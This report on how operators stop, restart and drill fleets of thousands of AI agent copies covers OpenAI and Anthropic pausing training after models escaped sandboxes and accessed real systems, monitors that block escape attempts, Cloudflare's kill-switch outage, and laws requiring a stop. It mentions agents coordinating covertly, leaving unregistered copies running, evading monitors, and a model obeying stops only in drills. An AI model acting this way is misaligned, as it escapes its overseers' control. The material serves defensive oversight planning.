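OpenAI restarted much more slowly after the attack. On July 20, it shut down the container service it used for training, and later restored the service with many more restrictions, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). It first reopened a limited route for running code, then reviewed each workload separately. Some workloads resumed under the new controls, and others needed more changes. ExploitGym stayed off, and even lower-risk cyber evaluations did not restart automatically.

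OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. As of August 18, a significant number of workloads on its next model, Astra, were still paused, and OpenAI was using smaller training runs to test its safeguards before starting the largest one. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the computing power for training experiments with Astra-class models went to runs that tested safety and security improvements. Restarting with safety work is a good approach because it also tests whether the new controls work.

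OpenAI lost a good deal of training by taking the slower approach, but restricting one model mostly moved work to others. On August 7, OpenAI restricted Astra further after finding that it might have critical cyber abilities. In the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in the training workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the fall. By these figures, the total fell by only about 2%. An operator who holds back one model should therefore expect the fleets running other models to grow, and check that the controls on those fleets are good enough.

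Anthropic also restarted its evaluations in stages. On July 30, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during tests. It paused its internal cyber evaluations only briefly, but paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks. Reuters reported on August 31 that the outside evaluations had resumed.

Anthropic paused training by environment, holding back higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. When it reported this at the end of August, most of the training had resumed, but some environments were waiting for human review and others for a better monitor. The pauses gave Anthropic time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

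The new monitor for evaluations looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a modified version for training, because a model that loses reward whenever the monitor catches it could learn to evade the monitor instead of stopping the behaviour.

To restart, outside testers also had to agree to check the sandbox before every evaluation and to have the model itself try to escape it, under close supervision and with no internet access. Anthropic also tells them to confirm that each challenge can be solved, which addresses the problem that OpenAI's first restart did not fix.

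A review of this kind depends on the reviewers' judgment. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them and required each one to pass a new review before further use. Reviewers sometimes dismissed real faults as false alarms, so some bad environments stayed in training.

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who called the pauses a good first step but said that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. The September 20 escape at OpenAI supports this criticism. It happened two months after the staged restart began, so reviewing workloads separately had not removed the underlying problem. A staged restart is still the better method, since a workload that has not restarted can't cause harm.

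### A restart procedure

For the fleet of 5,000 copies, a restart could have five steps, each with a condition that somebody can check. The numbers are examples.

| Step | Condition for going on |
|---|---|
| Find the cause | The fault reappears under the old setup, and does not appear in 60 runs with the fix |
| Clean the external state | Somebody has marked every logged write since the fault began as kept or removed, and has replaced every credential the agents could read |
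| Review queued tasks | Every task has a decision to run it, drop it or ask its owner |
| Restart a small share | 300 copies finish their longest usual tasks without the fault or any unexplained write |
| Reconnect the rest gradually | Error rates and waiting times stay normal for 15 minutes at each stage |

One named person should approve each step. OpenAI's planned protocol for such incidents will specify who can pause the work and who approves restoration.

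An account of the cause should explain both why the agents acted and how they managed it. In early July, responders could explain only how. Trying to reproduce the fault is a useful test, but a single replay proves little. When OpenAI replayed its long-running model's earlier failures with new safeguards, it noted that the model would not necessarily attempt the same action every time. The number of clean runs needed is calculated in the same way as for a sample of stopped copies. If a fault appeared in 30% of the old runs and has not been fixed, nine clean runs in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. A fault that appeared in 5% of runs requires 59 clean runs to meet the same threshold, which is why the table gives 60.

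The queue needs review because its tasks may be out of date, or the misbehaving agents may have created them. Suppose the stop lasted eight hours and left 5,000 interrupted tasks and 4,000 new ones. A program could approve tasks that only read information and drop those whose deadlines have passed. If that settles 90% of the 9,000, people must review the other 900, which takes 30 hours of staff time at two minutes each. Tasks created by agents should always go to a person. Interrupted tasks should wait until the operator knows the outcome of any action the agent had already sent.

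As with the sample of 300 checked after a stop, finding no fault in the first 300 copies suggests that any fault affects no more than about 1% of similar copies. The first 300 are a useful test only if their tasks include the hardest ones and they run for as long as usual. In the July attack, agents were more likely to join the message board when their tasks were harder and they did more reasoning, so a quick trial on easy tasks would probably have shown no problem. Three hundred copies may also be too few to show what thousands do together, so the operator should repeat the check at 1,000 copies before going on to 5,000.

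The last 4,000 copies shouldn't all reconnect at once. A stop can leave the inference servers without their cached work, so each copy may have to send its whole conversation again. If conversations average 100,000 tokens, that is 400 million in total. Servers with spare capacity for a million tokens a second would need 400 seconds to process them. Many harnesses will time out and retry before then, which adds to the load. Google's and Amazon's systems both had trouble recovering from overloads of this kind in 2025.

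The gateway can prevent this by admitting, say, eight copies a second. The last stage then takes a little over eight minutes and uses 80% of the spare capacity. Harnesses can also wait a random time before reconnecting, but a limit at the gateway works even if some of them don't. The limit also reduces the damage if the fault returns. If the operator stops admissions after one minute, only 480 of the 4,000 copies have reconnected.

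## Testing the stop before it is needed

OpenAI had an automatic stop in place on September 20, but it failed when an agent escaped. The delays calculated earlier for flags and leases are correct only if every part works as designed. An operator can check this only by deliberately stopping agents when nothing is wrong.

### A kill switch used on an unfamiliar rule

Cloudflare's staff had used their kill switch successfully in several incidents before it triggered the outage of December 5, 2025. Cloudflare's firewall holds part of each web request in memory for inspection. To protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites, the company was gradually raising the limit on that part from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. Staff noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. Customers didn't depend on the tool, so staff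 turned it off with the kill switch.

A Cloudflare rule has a filter, which selects traffic, and an action, such as "block" or "log". The test rules ran through a rule with the action "execute", which starts another set of rules. Nobody had used the kill switch on an "execute" rule before. Cloudflare explains the failure in its postmortem:

1. The servers received the order and correctly skipped the test rules.
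2. The firewall program then collected the results of all the rules. For each "execute" rule, it looked for a record that running the rule would have created.
3. For the skipped rule there was no such record, so the program failed and the visitor got an error page.

The stop therefore worked, and the old bug was in code that ran after it. A newer version of the program, written in a different language, handled the same order without trouble. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident three minutes after the change, but staff took another 21 minutes to reverse it.

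Staff had followed a well-defined procedure, so a review of the paperwork would probably have found nothing wrong. The blog Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) points out that a system designed to improve reliability caused the failure. Two weeks earlier, a change to database permissions had led to another large outage, which Prince describes in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025). One of the company's remedies, as quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025), was "Enabling more global kill switches for features". This is sensible, but each new switch also has to be tested on everything it might have to stop. In 2026 Cloudflare announced that it had completed the work that would have prevented both outages.

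An operator can list the untried cases in advance. Suppose there are five kinds of stop and four versions of the harness, and a copy can be waiting for the model, running a tool, waiting for a subagent or asleep until a scheduled time. That makes 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 combinations. Testing each combination on five copies takes only 400 copies, and a program can repeat the test whenever somebody changes the harness. The program should also check for later effects, such as whether the scheduler and the fleet display still work after the copies have stopped.

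### Setting up a drill

Other fields with dangerous equipment practise their emergency response at several levels. The US Department of Energy's *Emergency Management Program Review* (2019) has separate headings for training and drills, for readiness assurance, and for exercises. In emergency planning, a drill usually practises one task, such as shutting a valve, while an exercise tests the whole response. Software companies also test on live systems. Netflix built Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers to test whether the service keeps running. It does this during working hours, when engineers are there to make repairs.

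The easiest exercise to run is a tabletop, in which people talk through an invented emergency. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology describes two it ran in April and June 2025 about losing control of an AI system at a leading laboratory. It concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do. A tabletop can reveal that two teams each expect the other to give the order, but because no copies are stopped, it can't reveal a slow cache or a broken switch.

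To test the stop, the operator needs copies running in the ordinary production system, with the same gateway, scheduler and kind of credentials as real work. Their tasks should be harmless and not urgent, such as checking old documents for broken links. The copies that misbehave for the test can be scripted programs instead of the model. They might repeatedly request a forbidden address that the operator owns, which sets off the monitor without putting anyone at risk.

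A good drill also includes the conditions that make real stops difficult:

- **Missing copies.** The organisers start some copies by hand and keep them off the scheduler's list. The people carrying out the stop don't know how many there are.
- **A cut-off control plane.** The organisers disconnect one cluster as the order goes out. They can also block the usual login page, to see whether staff have another way in. Cloudflare promised similar emergency access, which it calls "break glass", after its outages.
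- **An absent decision maker.** The first person on the rota ignores the page. In another drill, that person should acknowledge it and then do nothing, since this is closer to what delayed OpenAI in September.
- **Subagents and background jobs.** Some copies start helpers shortly before the order, and some leave jobs running on rented machines.
- **Open writes.** Copies make bookings with a pretend hotel that belongs to the organisers. For some requests, the hotel makes the booking and withholds the reply.

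Open Security Architecture, which publishes security designs, recommends that an incident policy specify who may authorise a shutdown. Running a drill without the usual decision maker tests whether the deputy acts on that policy or still looks for someone senior.

The first drill should involve perhaps 50 copies, because the stop itself could damage the system, as Cloudflare's did. Someone outside the exercise should be able to call off the drill, and everyone taking part should know a phrase that means a real emergency has begun.

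Drills are weaker evidence for stops that need the agent's cooperation, because a model that recognises a drill may obey a stop message that it would ignore during real work.

### What to measure

The organisers should fix the definitions before the drill, since small differences in counting can turn a failure into a success.

| Measure | How to count it | A mistake that flatters the result |
|---|---|---|
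| Time from alert to order | From the monitor's first alert until the control plane accepts the order | Starting the clock when somebody reads the alert |
| Time until half, 99% and all copies have stopped | From the order to the end of each copy's last step | Leaving out copies that weren't on the list |
| Actions after the order | Every tool call that a copy starts after the order, according to the tools' own logs | Using only the harness's log |
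| Survivors | Copies still running after the longest expected delay | Counting copies that don't answer as stopped |
| Unresolved writes | Writes whose outcome the operator can't establish within an hour | Closing the entry because the copy has ended |
| Innocent work lost | Copy-hours of paused or repeated work by copies that did nothing wrong | Counting the pause but not the work that copies had to repeat |

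The operator needs good records for all of this. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers keep activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools that agents use. After a drill, the operator can test whether those records are sufficient by giving them to an investigator who took no part, asking for a timeline and comparing it with what the organisers did.

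### A sample report

Suppose a drill involves 5,000 copies, each making one tool call every 10 seconds. Forty of them follow the misbehaving script, and 20 of those are missing from the list. The drill uses the stop flag described earlier, which takes 40 seconds on average. Copies also hold five-minute leases, which they renew every 100 seconds, so that the 500 copies in the disconnected cluster eventually stop too. All the numbers are invented.

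| Measure | Target | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert to order | 20 minutes | 16 minutes | Yes |
| Half stopped | 1 minute | 48 seconds | Yes |
| 99% stopped | 6 minutes | 4 minutes 58 seconds | Yes |
| All stopped | 10 minutes | Not within an hour | No |
| Tool calls after the order | 20,000 | 33,948 | No |
| Survivors after an hour | 0 | 3 | No |
| Background jobs still running after an hour | 0 | 9 of 50 | No |
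| Writes unresolved after an hour | 0 | 4 of 30 | No |
| Innocent work lost | 5,000 copy-hours | 4,876 copy-hours | Yes |

The drill failed, although a manager who saw only the first three rows would think it had gone well. The 99% figure is especially misleading for this fleet. One percent of 5,000 is 50 copies, so the operator could reach that target with all 40 misbehaving copies still running.

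The time from alert to order was acceptable and well inside the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August rule allows for ruling out a false alarm. The page went to the deputy after five minutes without a response from the absent person. The deputy acknowledged it two minutes later and gave the order nine minutes after that. Shortening the first wait to two minutes would be an easy improvement.

The extra tool calls came mainly from the disconnected cluster.

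| Copies | Number | Average time to stop | Calls after the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list and in contact | 4,480 | 40 seconds | 17,920 |
| In the disconnected cluster | 500 | 250 seconds | 12,500 |
| Missing from the list, found later | 17 | 24 minutes | 2,448 |
| Missing from the list, never found | 3 | Still running after an hour | 1,080 |

The 20 copies missing from the list made only about a tenth of all these calls, but 98% of the calls by misbehaving copies. They made 3,528 calls, while the 20 misbehaving copies on the list made about 80 before the flag stopped them. This is the most serious result in the report, because the stop worked best on copies that were behaving properly.

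In this example, the missing copies could keep running because the lease service renewed the lease of any harness with a valid credential. The service should refuse unregistered copies. Cutting the lease to one minute would reduce the disconnected cluster's calls from 12,500 to about 2,500, but it would raise renewals across the fleet from 50 to 250 a second. With both changes, the total would be about 20,400 calls, still slightly over the target.

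The pretend hotel withheld its replies to 30 writes, and the team established an outcome for 26 of them. The organisers own the hotel, so they know which bookings it made, and they find that the team got one of the 26 wrong. In a real incident, nobody would have noticed that mistake until a guest arrived and had no room.

The target for innocent work was too loose. The operator kept all the copies paused for the full hour, although most were doing harmless tasks and had stopped within about a minute. Resuming the innocent copies after 15 minutes would have reduced the loss to about 1,160 copy-hours. In a real incident, the operator could do this only after identifying the innocent copies.

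Planted copies also help to estimate how many real unregistered copies the search missed. The team found 17 of the 20 planted copies, or 85%. Suppose the same search also found 34 real unregistered copies. If those were as hard to find as the planted ones, there were about 34 / 0.85 = 40 in total, and about six are still running. The estimate is too low if the real copies are better hidden than the planted ones, which seems likely when agents created the real ones.

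Even ten successful drills in a row are limited evidence, because they are still compatible with a stop that fails about a quarter of the time. An operator can't stop 5,000 copies every day to gather more evidence, but could stop 50 every week and run the full drill a few times a year.

### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to explicitly requiring a stop. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it "in a safe state".

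This duty doesn't apply yet. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for systems built into products. The stand-alone group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. A coding agent would usually fall outside these categories.

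Article 14 refers to "the system" and doesn't mention copies. If a bank uses 5,000 copies of one agent to assess loan applications, the natural reading is that the system includes all of them, so a button that stops one copy wouldn't be enough. The phrase "safe state" may matter as much in practice. Killing the agents and leaving hundreds of transactions half-finished would be hard to describe as a halt in a safe state, so operators in these fields have a reason to build in pauses at safe points.

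The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Under item MANAGE 2.4, organisations should have mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate AI systems that behave inconsistently with their intended use, and should assign responsibility for using those mechanisms. An operator could meet this wording by naming a responsible person and providing a switch, even if the switch has never been used to stop more than one copy.

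State laws focus on reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework covering how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Developers must report such an incident within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours.

| Requirement | Position in early December 2026 | Does it demand a tested stop of many copies? |
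|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but not yet applicable to high-risk systems | No. It demands a way to stop the system, with no time limit or drill |
| NIST's MANAGE 2.4 | Voluntary | No. It asks for a mechanism and for people responsible for it |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No. It demands a published framework and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | No. Its incident provisions concern reporting |

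SB 53 could still have some indirect effect, because California can fine a large developer for not following its own framework. A developer that wrote a quarterly fleet-wide drill into its framework would have a legal reason to carry it out. But the law doesn't require developers to include such a drill, and the risk of a fine gives them a reason to keep the wording vague.

Canada has issued new federal recommendations on restricting agents' access and limiting the damage if something goes wrong (Kervin, 2026, *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines*). Restricting access reduces what an agent can do before the stop order arrives, though it doesn't make the agent stop any faster.

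### What laboratories publish about their plans

Most large AI developers have published a policy on dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of them, and one common element is a commitment to halt deployment if a model develops capabilities of concern before the necessary safeguards are ready. This commitment covers when a company should withhold a model, but not how staff would stop several thousand copies that are already running. A company could keep the commitment and still be slow to stop those copies.

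The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) looked more directly at plans for controlling models inside eight companies. The institute, which campaigns for stronger AI regulation, found no public control plan from Anthropic or OpenAI. In its policy, Anthropic promised to explain how it had reduced the risks of misaligned models, with measures such as monitoring, but only once AI could fully automate the work of junior researchers. OpenAI's policy tied safeguards for large-scale internal use to a "High" rating for cyber capabilities.

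That comparison dates from November 2025, before the incidents that led both companies to stop agents and describe how they did it. OpenAI has since published its 30-minute rule, its guidelines for safety cases and its plan for tools to halt evaluations. These are much closer to a stop plan than anything in the comparison.

Google DeepMind published a plan in June 2026 that recommends stronger safeguards as models become more capable, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026). Companies would begin by evaluating what agents do, then add monitoring and alerts. At some point, they might also need infrastructure that can limit an agent's access or shut it down in real time. Leaving the shutdown until last is questionable, since an operator who gets an alert needs some way to act on it. Building and testing a stop also takes time, so a company that waits until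 its agents are dangerous will rely on one it has hardly used.

OpenAI has probably given the most specific public figure. According to 日本時事新聞, the automatic stop in OpenAI's offline training environments takes effect within 35 seconds. That is far better than the two and a half hours of September 20, and outsiders can hold the company to that promise. The figure would be more useful with a drill report that gave the number of copies, how long the last one took to stop and whether any were missing from the list.
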